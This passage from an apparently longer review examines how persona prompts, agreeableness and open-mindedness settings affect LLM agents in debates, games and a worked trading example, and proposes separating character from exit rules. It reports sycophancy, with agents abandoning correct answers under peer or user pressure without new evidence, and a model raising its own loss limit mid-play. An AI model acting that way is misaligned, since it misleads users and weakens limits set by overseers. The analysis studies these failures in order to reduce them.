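Persona effects carried over best when the description pointed to an action available in every story. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" tended to talk more than the others in all three stories. To test whether the wording was responsible, Wang and colleagues rewrote the description in abstract terms, with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". They scored the persona's consistency by correlating its differences from the other personas across each pair of stories. The score fell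 from 0.22 to 0.01 for this persona and from 0.86 to 0.37 for a second one.

The rewrites were also much harder to understand, which may have caused some of the loss. A plain rewrite without action words would have been a better control. The number of action words in a persona also doesn't predict whether it will carry over. The "quick intuitive" persona contained no action words from the researchers' list but was the second most consistent, because its habit of skimming and moving on shows up in any game.

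The story affected how GPT-4o followed even explicit instructions. When Wang and colleagues told it to make at least 60% of its actions a particular type, it usually took more actions of that type, but the size of the increase depended on the game.

The description of one persona in the study separates seizing from freezing. The "confident decisive" investigator commits quickly and doesn't look for contradicting information, but is "willing to change mind if new information contradicts conclusion". Its behaviour was very consistent across stories in Llama 3.1 70B (a score of 0.73) but not at all consistent in GPT-OSS-120B (−0.15). The study measured how agents gathered information and didn't report whether this persona changed its mind when new information contradicted its conclusion.

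### From a personality to a way of playing

A developer can also supply the link between a character and its actions. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) did this for PERIL, a game of world conquest similar to Risk. Before the game, the language model sets weights for simple rules, such as attacking when the attacker has more units than the defender. A program then picks every move at random, favouring those with higher weights, so the model never makes a move itself.

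Licato and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights for 50 personas. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the list of rules and chose the weights. In the second method, the model answered a personality questionnaire in character, without seeing the rules, and its answers determined the weights. One item was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Agreement added points to rules for expanding into quiet areas and subtracted points from opposing rules.

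Each rule's points, divided by the maximum possible, give a score r between −1 and 1. With the published settings, the weight is

5 + 47.5r if r is positive

5 + 0.1r if r is zero or negative

Full agreement raises a weight from the default of 5 to 52.5, while full rejection lowers it only to 4.9. A cautious character can therefore strongly favour safe moves, but it never rules out reckless ones.

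With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, personas rated as more strategic thinkers tended to play better. The correlation between this rating and the final skill score was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another. With direct weights, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. A geopolitical strategist finished first in one questionnaire tournament, and a small child laughing at a street performer finished last.

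Licato and colleagues conclude that a persona alone may not produce substantially different decisions. But the direct players' rankings were more consistent between tournaments (a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players). The direct weights must have made some repeatable difference to play, even if it had little to do with how strategic the character sounded. The questionnaire's advantage also came partly from its designers, who decided what each trait should mean on the board. GPT-4 drafted the items and the researchers edited them.

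The weights stay fixed throughout the game. A player whose attacks keep failing can't lower its weight on attacking, whatever its persona, so every player in PERIL keeps the same strategy by design.

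## Debaters told how open-minded or agreeable to be

Unlike a PERIL player, a debating agent can change its answer whenever another agent speaks. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with three models in which agents changed their minds more often when a line in the prompt set a higher level of open-mindedness. But they also abandoned the better-supported side of a dispute more often.

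### Five levels of open-mindedness

Each agent in the study has a "belief box", a list of statements in its prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each. At strength 1 the agent barely defends the belief, and at strength 5 it is "deeply committed" to it. A separate line sets the agent's open-mindedness, also from 1 to 5. Bilgin and colleagues describe the intended effect with a formula:

new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument

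In the formula, open-mindedness runs from 0 to 1, and an argument against the belief has negative force. If an agent holds a belief at strength 5 and hears an objection with a force of −3, the belief falls to 2 if the agent's open-mindedness is 1, and to 4.4 if it is 0.2. The agents read a description of their level and judged for themselves rather than calculating this. But the formula shows the problem with a single setting, which is that it multiplies the force of every argument, good or bad.

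The first test used 46 disputes about professional ethics from a dataset called Aporia. Each has a winning and a losing argument about whether someone broke a rule. The agent received one argument as its own, read the other, and said whether it had changed its stance. The more open-minded agents were told to be, the more often they switched, both from the losing argument to the winning one and from the winning argument to the losing one.

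The wording of the levels explains much of this. The full level 5 instruction is "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance", while level 1 tells the agent to dismiss opposing arguments without considering them. An agent that switches at level 5 is following its instructions, however weak the argument. Levels 2 and 3 test open-mindedness better because the agent should change its stance only if the opposing argument is strong, but they are nearly identical, with the agent "reluctant" to change at level 2 and "hesitant" at level 3.

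Whether more changes help depends on how often the agent was right to begin with. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, gives the arithmetic for teams, and it works for a single agent too:

gain in accuracy = share initially wrong × recovery − share initially right × breakage

Recovery is the share of wrong answers that end up right, and breakage is the share of right answers that end up wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between two answers, is right 70% of the time, and always hears the case for the other answer. If it switches 10% of the time, equally often whether it is right or wrong, its accuracy falls by 4 points. If a prompt to be more open-minded raises the switching rate to 50%, its accuracy falls by 20 points instead. If the agent corrects half of its wrong answers but abandons only a tenth of its right ones, its accuracy rises by 8 points.

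### One agent against several

Bilgin and colleagues then had a single agent defend the correct answer, or the winning side, against opponents who all held the same opposing view. The debates lasted four rounds and used Aporia and 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Every agent was assigned the highest open-mindedness and belief strength. The table shows how often the single agent changed its belief.

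| Model | MMLU, one opponent | MMLU, three opponents | Aporia, one opponent | Aporia, four opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that peer pressure affects agents and that its effect depends on group size. Group size did matter, but in four of the six comparisons the agent changed its belief less often against the larger group. Only Phi-4 on Aporia did so much more often.

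These rates are surprisingly low for agents told to accept opposing arguments. But the same prompt also told them to defend their beliefs, and the description of strength 5 calls for "a firm defense". Because these instructions conflict, the results may mostly show which one each model followed. The study also had no baseline without an open-mindedness level, so GPT-4o-mini may rarely change its position by default.

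Another missing control is an agent that reconsiders its answer alone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using GPT-4o on exam questions where five copies of the model had disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the agents changed 37% of their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so counting all changed answers can greatly exaggerate the effect of debate.

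Of the answers that GPT-4o agents kept on reconsideration, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw only what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Showing the agents their peers' full reasoning made individual answers somewhat more accurate, but the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions, the same as when the agents reconsidered alone.

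### The advantage of speaking first

In Bilgin and colleagues' debates, all the agents used the same model. If one agent is more capable than the others, making it less willing to yield could help the group. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested this with teams of one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model, using ten combinations of models and four benchmarks of difficult multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the team's answer.

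The strong agent's influence is the percentage of questions on which the team ended up with the strong model's answer, counting only questions where the two models gave different answers when working alone and the team ended up with one of those answers. The table gives averages over all teams and benchmarks. The agents in the first two rows had no personality prompt, but every agent in the study had an expert role.

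| Team | Strong agent's influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong agent speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Speaks last and is less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Speaks last and is more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Speaks last, weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Speaks last and is less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

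Speaking first gave the strong agent 21 points more influence and made the team 2.3 points more accurate. Only the first speaker answers without seeing anyone else's view. When the strong agent speaks last, it has already seen two matching answers. These look like independent support, even though they come from copies of one model and the second copy had read the first one's answer.

In one debate, the question was what determines the standard dimensions of a machine key, the small piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, the strong agent correctly answered that it was the shaft's diameter. In the debate, the two weak agents said it was the key's thickness, and the strong agent agreed without ever giving its own answer. With a less agreeable persona, the strong agent defended the shaft's diameter and criticized the weak agents' reasoning, and both switched to its answer in the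 next round.

On average, making the strong agent less agreeable recovered about 10 of the 21 points of lost influence and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. But letting the strong agent speak first, with no personality prompt, worked slightly better. Making the strong agent more agreeable lowered the team's accuracy by 5.1 points, to slightly below the 62.3% that the strong model scored alone.

How stubborn an agent should be depends on how likely it is to be right. The disagreeable persona helped when the strong agent had it, but the team lost 2.4 points when the weak agents had it. Adding agreeable weak agents raised the strong agent's influence by another 3 points but lowered accuracy by 0.9, perhaps because the weak agents stopped raising useful objections.

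### The trait's name and its instructions

The two agreeableness prompts give agents different reasons to change their answers. The less agreeable agent should resist changing its answer "unless strong counter-evidence is provided", while the more agreeable one should move towards compromise "when disagreements persist". Persistent disagreement adds no new evidence about the right answer, and a multiple-choice question has no middle position, so the second prompt is close to an instruction to be sycophantic.

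Xu and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that named the trait but didn't say how to behave. They ran it with one team, in which Gemini 3 Flash spoke after two copies of GPT-4o-mini. The table shows that team's published results, averaged over the four benchmarks, with the shorter prompt, the longer prompt and no personality prompt.

| Strong agent's prompt | Influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
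| No personality | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Less agreeable, with instruction | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Less agreeable, trait name only | 82.7% | 74.2% |
| More agreeable, with instruction | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| More agreeable, trait name only | 78.6% | 71.3% |

Most of the effect on influence seems to come from telling debaters when to change an answer. Naming the trait moved influence in the expected direction, but by much less. Of the short prompts that Xu and colleagues tried, the low-agreeableness prompt gave the most accurate answers, but it did no better than having no personality prompt. With only one team, a difference of a point or so could be chance.

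### Teams that keep their first vote

Kwak studied leaders that are fixed procedures, with no personality text. In each team, three agents answered independently, and their majority answer became the first vote. Every procedure started from the same first answers, so any later difference came from what the leader did.

Kwak compared three kinds of leader with plain discussion, using 12 combinations of three open-weight models and four sets of tasks. A "transactional" leader checks each answer, accepts it or sends it back for revision, and closes the discussion once two of the three agents agree. A "transformational" leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore. A "situational" leader reopens the discussion if the answers differ and otherwise moves towards a decision.

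The transactional leader nearly always kept the result of the first vote, correcting 0.7% of wrong majorities and overturning 0.2% of right ones. The situational leader corrected the most wrong majorities, at 14.0%, but overturned 4.1% of right ones. The transformational leader corrected 10.6% and also overturned 4.1%, while plain discussion corrected 7.5% and overturned 2.1%.

By the formula above, the situational leader's corrections outweigh its damage only if the first vote is wrong more than about 23% of the time. Accuracy therefore rarely changed. Of 36 comparisons with the first vote, only two showed a significant gain, both for Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. The first vote there was right only 42.7% of the time, and the situational leader corrected 28.5% of the wrong majorities and spoiled about 18% of the right ones:

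0.573 × 0.285 − 0.427 × 0.18 ≈ 0.086

This nearly matches the measured gain of 8.7 points. It was also the only case where a leader did significantly better than plain discussion, by 8 points. On hard mathematics problems, Gemma 4 31B corrected 76% of its wrong majorities in plain discussion but only 39% with the situational leader.

In Kwak's experiment, a leader that chose from the same actions at random corrected only 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for the situational leader on the same questions. The benefit therefore came from the rule about when to reopen a discussion, not merely from the option to reopen one.

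Teams without a leader can also keep their first answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended complete debates with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases. Instructing a challenger to disagree only raised the share of cases in which recipients changed their option from 6.4% to 7.7%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in the minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one, as one would expect if agents favour their first answers.

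### Giving in without being persuaded

An agent that changes its answer may only be going along with the group. The equal executives may also have been going along with each other when their pairs escalated in 99.2% of runs. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) counts such agreement as sycophancy when the agent puts harmony ahead of its task.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of this inside four open-weight models. Their questions require a step that nobody states. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The agent gave in 8% of the time with Qwen3.5-4B, 25% with Gemma 4 E4B, 39% with Qwen3.6-27B and 90% with Llama 3.1 8B. With five peers, Gemma gave in only 8% of the time, so a larger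 group wasn't always more persuasive, as in Bilgin and colleagues' debates.

As each agent began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal activity into words. In three of the four models, the original country was still detectable in agents that had given in, well above the level for an unrelated country. In Llama it was barely detectable until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. (Hiding that answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in 89% of the time instead of 8%, another sign of how strongly a visible earlier answer holds a model in place.)

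This shows that agreement in a debate is poor evidence that the arguments have changed how an agent understands the question. It doesn't prove that the agents still believed their first answer, because a model can work out "Spain" again just by reading the question. Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise, not a belief. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found the opposite pattern on public-policy questions and moral trade-offs, where the answers researchers read out privately from Qwen3.5-9B changed 15–20 points more often during debate than the answers it wrote.

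### Resisting pressure and resisting evidence

An agent should usually hold its position when pressed without a new reason, but if it holds out against good evidence, it is clinging. A persona described only as "agreeable" or "firm" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Models given agreeable personas tend to yield to pressure more than those given disagreeable ones. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and thousands of prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

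Yet in the same nine models, the average persona agreed less often than the model did without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 36% to 5%. Most of this model's personas made it less sycophantic, but comparing only the personas with each other would have suggested that agreeableness makes it sycophantic. However, the software recognized agreement by keywords, so it may have missed characters who agreed in their own style. The prompts also contained opinions without evidence, so the study can't show whether the disagreeable characters would have listened to a good argument.

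The less sycophantic models that Shapira and colleagues tested could be very stubborn. The researchers measured how often models abandoned their own answer for a different one suggested by either the user or a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of the source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the trustworthy source's suggestions, even though on half the questions its initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Both models adopted the source's suggestions only about 1.3 times as often as the user's.

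Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to follow the trustworthy source as well as the user, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). One reason may be that the models weren't mainly trying to please anyone, since they followed a user's wrong claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. If a model accepts a wrong claim because it treats every claim as evidence, a prompt that makes it harder to persuade will probably also make it ignore good evidence.

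Hao and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged independence from peers in the fifth of cases where an agent seemed most likely to copy them. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful changes by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

Training can have a much larger side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested small models with two kinds of follow-up message. In one, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, they supplied relevant evidence. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure on a fact-checking task, it gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading the evidence.

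A model can resist pressure and still correct its errors, though. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 54% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Llama corrected only slightly more of its wrong answers, 61%, but abandoned 71% of its correct ones. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama on both kinds of example, it gave in to pressure 26.4 points less often on the fact-checking task and corrected its errors about as often as before. But after the same training, Qwen gave in more often on three of the four datasets.

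*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) adds a third test, whether a model rejects a claim from a source that the prompt describes as unreliable. A model could pass the first two tests with a crude rule, such as changing its answer whenever a message cites a source but not when a user merely objects. A trading agent with that rule would keep a sound plan when its user complained, but drop it if a message cited a report from an analyst who is usually wrong.

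## Keeping the character fixed while the plan can change

An agent should keep its character when someone presses it to change, but drop a plan when the results show it isn't working. A single line about firmness or open-mindedness can't do both, because it tends to change how the agent responds to both pressure and evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, separated the two for a related problem, an assistant's stored record of what its user wants. They call this record a "persona" and its corruption over a long conversation "persona drift", so their results concern the user's preferences, not the agent's character.

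### When to rewrite a stored preference

Their method, CORE, stores each preference as a set of probabilities, including one for "unknown". Suppose a user has told an investment assistant that they want low-risk investments, and later remarks that they feel like something exciting this week. CORE handles the remark in four steps:

1. It scores what the remark suggests about each stored preference, including the possibility that it suggests nothing.
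2. It measures how relevant and how ambiguous the remark is, and how much it conflicts with the record.
3. It chooses COMMIT, DEFER or IGNORE. Only COMMIT allows the record to change. DEFER keeps an unresolved hint out of the record, and IGNORE discards anything irrelevant or openly temporary.
4. After a COMMIT, a gate between 0 and 1 sets the size of the change.

For a preference with two possible values, the update amounts to

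new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^gate

If the record gives "low risk" a probability of 80% and a message favours "high risk" by a factor of 6, a gate of 1 lowers that probability to 40%, a gate of 0.5 lowers it to 62%, and a gate of 0 leaves it at 80%.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote PERSIST, a set of simulated conversations of about 13 turns each. In the anchoring phase, the user establishes lasting preferences. The fluctuation phase adds moods and vague hints, like the remark about excitement. In the confrontation phase, the user pushes against one of these preferences without a good reason, appealing instead to authority, what other people do, emotion, urgency, an exchange of favours or the relationship itself. The assistant can pass by keeping the preference, answering cautiously or asking what the user means. It may also adapt if the user has clearly changed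 their mind.

The table compares CORE with RLPA, the strongest rival method, on the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The last row comes from a different benchmark, ALOE.

| Measure | RLPA | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the established preference under stress | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| Didn't comply blindly with pressure | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| Probability placed on wrong values | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Held the right value after reliable evidence | 68.8% | 71.7% |

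CORE improved resistance by 9 or 10 points and correct updating by about 3. The updating figure also counts evidence that merely confirmed a preference, so it is a weak test of whether CORE can reverse one. In a separate check of reversals, when the user announced a lasting change, the new preference immediately became the most likely value, at 58%, and rose to 82% over two more turns. When the user was tentative, CORE switched on the next turn, after confirmation. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for these reversals and no comparison with RLPA, so the evidence that CORE preserves commitments is much stronger than the evidence that it revises them well.

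A trader's working thesis needs a different rule. CORE treats conflict with the record as a reason for caution, which makes sense when people say things they don't mean. That reason doesn't apply to a losing trade, and an agent that discounts results because they conflict with its thesis is clinging to it by definition. Deferring judgment is also risky. One loss is always weak evidence, and CORE doesn't store deferred hints separately, so an agent that judged each loss on its own could set aside ten in a row without considering them together.

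### Holding the default character in place

An agent can also lose its assigned character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that stopped being Paul but still remembered being him.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stabilise a model's character from inside the model. They had three open-weight models answer the same 240 questions as 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost, and recorded each model's average internal activity for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the activity of the model's default helpful character. This gave them a direction they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

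In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position, so this drift looks more like a reaction to the topic than a gradual loss of character.

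Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a floor for the model's position along the axis. If the floor is 5, the software raises a position of 3 by 2 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Scores on four tests of ability didn't fall.

However, capping keeps the model close to the default assistant, and an assigned role may be far from it. Analysts and consultants are close to the assistant end of the axis, so the method might suit a sober trading persona, but it would probably pull a flamboyant speculator back towards the default. Each language may also need its own floor, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English don't transfer. Lu and colleagues didn't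 test whether capping affects how readily a model changes its plans.

### A prompt in four parts

Since character and plans need different rules for change, a developer could write them as separate parts of the prompt. Here is a proposal for a trading agent:

> Character: You are Ines, a calm trader. You write short, plain notes and never blame anyone for a loss.  
> Aims and limits: Make money for the client after fees. Stake $100 on each trade. Report every loss. Stop for good if total losses reach $500.  
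> Working thesis: There is a 70% probability that shares that jump on good earnings news keep rising the next day. The plan wins 60% of its trades if this is true and 45% if it is false.  
> Exit rule: The software updates the probability after every result. If it falls below 50%, stop buying, but keep scoring the signals without money. Start again only if it rises above 60%. A request without new facts doesn't change the probability. A separate reviewer decides on any exception.

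A win earns $100, a loss costs $100, and each trade carries a $5 fee. On average, the plan makes $15 a trade if the thesis is true and loses $15 if it is false, so the exit rule uses a 50% threshold. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies the odds that the thesis is true by 0.60/0.45, or 1.33, and a loss multiplies them by 0.40/0.55, or 0.73.

| Round | Result | Total profit | Probability of thesis | Next action |
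|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $0 | 70% | Buy |
| 1 | Win | +$95 | 76% | Buy |
| 2 | Loss | −$10 | 69% | Buy |
| 3 | Loss | −$115 | 62% | Buy |
| 4 | Win | −$20 | 69% | Buy |
| 5 | Loss | −$125 | 61% | Buy |
| 6 | Loss | −$230 | 54% | Buy |
| 7 | Loss | −$335 | 46% | Stop buying |
| 8 | Loss, no money staked | −$335 | 38% | Stay out |
| 9 | Win, no money staked | −$335 | 45% | Stay out |
| 10 | Loss, no money staked | −$335 | 37% | Stay out |

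After round 1, Ines might write, "I'm up $95 after the fee. One good trade proves little." After round 7, she might write, "I'm down $335 in total. The thesis is now more likely false than true, so I have stopped buying." Suppose the client replies after round 8 that a real trader would get back in. The message contains no facts, so the probability stays at 38%, and Ines can answer, "I understand the frustration. The results don't support buying yet." Her plan has changed completely, but she has kept the same tone and stayed honest about losses.

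An agent that gave every result half its proper weight would still be at 54% after round 10. It would have kept buying and lost another $115.

The exit rule will sometimes stop a sound plan. For the probability to fall from 70% to 50%, the results have to be 2.33 times as likely under the rival thesis as under the current one. If the current thesis is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/2.33, or 43%, however long the trading continues. A mistaken stop does limited harm because it isn't final. Prices are public, so Ines can keep scoring her signals at no cost, and the probability of a true thesis will eventually climb back above 60%.

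Experiments support several parts of this design, but only separately:

| Part | What experiments have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Stabilising a model's default character; keeping persona text apart from actions | That separation reduces clinging |
| Aims and limits | A single concrete rule about holding cash | Limits that stay in force under a strong persona |
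| Working thesis | Beliefs stored outside a model that has no trading persona | The same for a trader with a character |
| Exit rule | Listed reasons to quit risky tasks; limits set in advance for people | A probability limit for a failing plan |

Some existing designs divide the prompt similarly. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps an agent's role and style in a fixed file, separate from its memory and current task. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) splits a persona into a stable core and a changing state, but puts longer-lived commitments in the core. A trading thesis shouldn't go in the core, because the agent may then treat a forecast as part of its identity.

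A model reads its whole prompt together, so one part can influence another even when they have separate headings. Xi (2026), in *Persona-Execution Separation*, proposes a stronger barrier, with the persona and the component that acts running in separate systems connected by a controlled bridge. In a pilot platform for financial institutions, changing the persona in five configurations never required rechecking the acting component. Xi was testing whether companies can edit a persona without disturbing audited work, so the result doesn't show that the acting component abandons bad plans.

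### Beliefs outside the model

In this design, the software updates the probability instead of Ines, because models often recognise that a fact weakens a hypothesis but keep the hypothesis anyway. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for simulated conversations. One model puts an agent's opinion into words, another scores how far each message supports either side, and a fixed rule updates the listener's opinion. A single number sets how stubborn the listener is. With four different models, the researchers could correctly rank the stubbornness settings from how the agents' opinions moved. Designers can therefore control how an agent talks separately from how it learns.

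Their update rule would be a bad choice for Ines because the rule itself would make an agent cling to its starting opinion. The researchers wanted disagreements to last, so the rule gradually discards evidence but always keeps the starting opinion. With their setting for stubborn agents, an agent that began at 80% and received only opposing messages would level off at about 66%. The scorer can also be biased. When all the agents were easily persuaded, their opinions should have settled near 50%, but they settled at 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% with Llama 4 Scout, because small misreadings in one direction added up. The same problem could affect updates based on news, but not those based on a trade's profit, which needs no such interpretation.

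*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a store of rules about its surroundings. Each rule specifies the result an action will have under certain conditions, and an experiment could prove it wrong. Before running an experiment, the agent decides what would count for or against the rule. This is stricter than the estimate, verify and update steps that helped household agents. A rule can guide plans only after it has passed independent tests on different occasions. Later counterexamples narrow, suspend or retire it.

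In one household task, an agent without such rules tried to cool a mug while the fridge was on the other side of the kitchen. Nothing happened, and the agent did not recover within the limit of 50 decisions. An agent with EvoBelief had learned from cooling other objects that it must stand at the open fridge. It walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

In a harder test with a series of 40 puzzles, one key opened the door in the first 20 and a different key opened it in the rest. The agent was not told about the change. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded before and after the switch.

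| Puzzle | No learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| The door needs a second, empty-handed action to open | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |
| Easier control puzzle | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |

The rates before the switch were low partly because the agent was still experimenting in the early puzzles. When the old key stopped working, the agent retired its rule, experimented again and found a new one. These agents had no assigned character, so nobody knows whether a "steadfast" one would retire its rules as readily. Also, a key either works or doesn't, whereas a sound trading plan loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy settings call for statistical tests, and the probability in Ines's prompt serves that purpose.

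### Who should write the exit rule

Research on human managers suggests that the agent shouldn't write its own exit rule. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives tended to stay committed to failing new products. Neither better information nor a stopping rule they chose themselves at launch helped much. The most effective remedies were committing in advance to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new person to make the decision. Self-chosen limits were similarly weak in the gambling experiments, where GPT-4.1-mini raised its own target during play in about half of its games.

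Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, also found that setting minimum targets in advance was among the best remedies, along with making bad outcomes less threatening. Some of their findings may not hold up. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* page, part of a catalogue of replications, lists a failed replication from 2021, but it concerned the effects of holding people accountable, not of setting targets.

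For an agent, the new decision-maker could be a fresh copy of the model with no persona, given the thesis, the results and the stakes but none of the earlier notes. This is a proposal, but it fits the finding that a model changes its answer more readily when it can't see its earlier one. In the same experiments, Gemma abandoned good answers because of worthless advice, so the fresh copy should see the numbers and not Ines's opinion or the client's.

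The wording of an exit rule matters too. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions left out something important, so carrying on could cause harm. Telling the agents they could quit whenever they wanted raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit in four listed situations raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks when given only permission and 72% when given the list, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit when given the list. Quitting an unclear task is different from leaving a plan that has started to fail, but the results suggest that an instruction like "you may change your mind" is too weak.

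The right limit depends on which mistake costs more. *TRACE* (2026) borrows a standard statistical test that adds up evidence until it crosses a limit. The limit for giving up is

b / (1 − a)

where b is the acceptable chance of dropping a true thesis and a is the acceptable chance of accepting a false one. If a developer accepts 10% for b and 20% for a, the agent should give up only once the evidence is 8 to 1 against the thesis. After Ines's ten rounds, it is only about 4 to 1 against, so this test would have kept her trading. Her own rule is quicker to stop because she can restart cheaply. A company that would have to dismiss its staff and break contracts should demand more evidence before it gives up.

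An agent also has good reason to keep a plan when other people rely on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when an agent should patch a damaged plan and when it should start again. Suppose a patched travel plan is worth $900 and changes two bookings, while a new plan is worth $1,000 and changes eight. If each changed booking costs other people $20, the patched plan is better, at $860 against $840. If each costs $10, the new plan is better, at $920 against $880. An observer who left out those costs could mistake sensible persistence for clinging. Tewari's model also implies that once replanning takes language models almost no effort, the old plan's value to other people is the only reason to prefer a worse patched plan to a new one. Nobody else depends on Ines's next trade, so she has little reason to delay changing her plan.

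### Whether the persona is worth having

Leaving the persona out would be simpler than building safeguards around it. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) compared agents without a persona to agents given one of 23 identities unrelated to the task, such as a religion or a job. DeepSeek V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt gave it the identity "from Africa". Scores on database and operating-system tasks changed much less, usually by 2 to 5 points.

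The identities sometimes improved performance. DeepSeek's card-game score rose to 77.0 with the identity "White", and its success on household tasks rose with five of the six racial and geographic identities. Small changes in the household scores mean little, because all the scores shown for those identities are multiples of 2. That suggests there were only 50 tasks, so a gain of 4 points would be two tasks. The baseline also left out the scripted exchange that introduced the identity, so some of the effect may come from having any introduction at all. Even so, a developer who gives an agent a colourful background can't assume that it will affect only the agent's style.

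A persona with relevant expertise can still make a model less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested expert personas on six older and mostly small models. Accuracy on exam questions fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Coding scores also fell. But the personas improved writing, formatting and information extraction, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

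These results suggest using the persona to write the text people will read, but not to make decisions. A model without a persona could choose Ines's trades, and a second call to the model could write her notes in character. This requires an extra call, but the context would contain no description of her temperament when the agent decides whether to keep its strategy. It wouldn't work for a simulated investor whose personality is supposed to shape the trades. The developer of such an agent needs to include the persona when the agent makes decisions and measure how it affects them.

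### A test for clinging

A developer can test this by giving the agent prepared records of Ines's trades. Half the runs use the full character, and the other half use the same prompt without it. Both versions include the aims, the thesis and the starting probability of 70%. The developer should leave out the exit rule at first, because it could hide the persona's effect.

| Condition | Record | Correct probability | Correct action |
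|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 7 wins, 3 losses | 87% | Stay |
| Bad results | 3 wins, 7 losses | 37% | Leave |
| Pressure without evidence | 5 wins, 5 losses, then a message urging the agent to quit or to carry on | 67% | Stay after either message |

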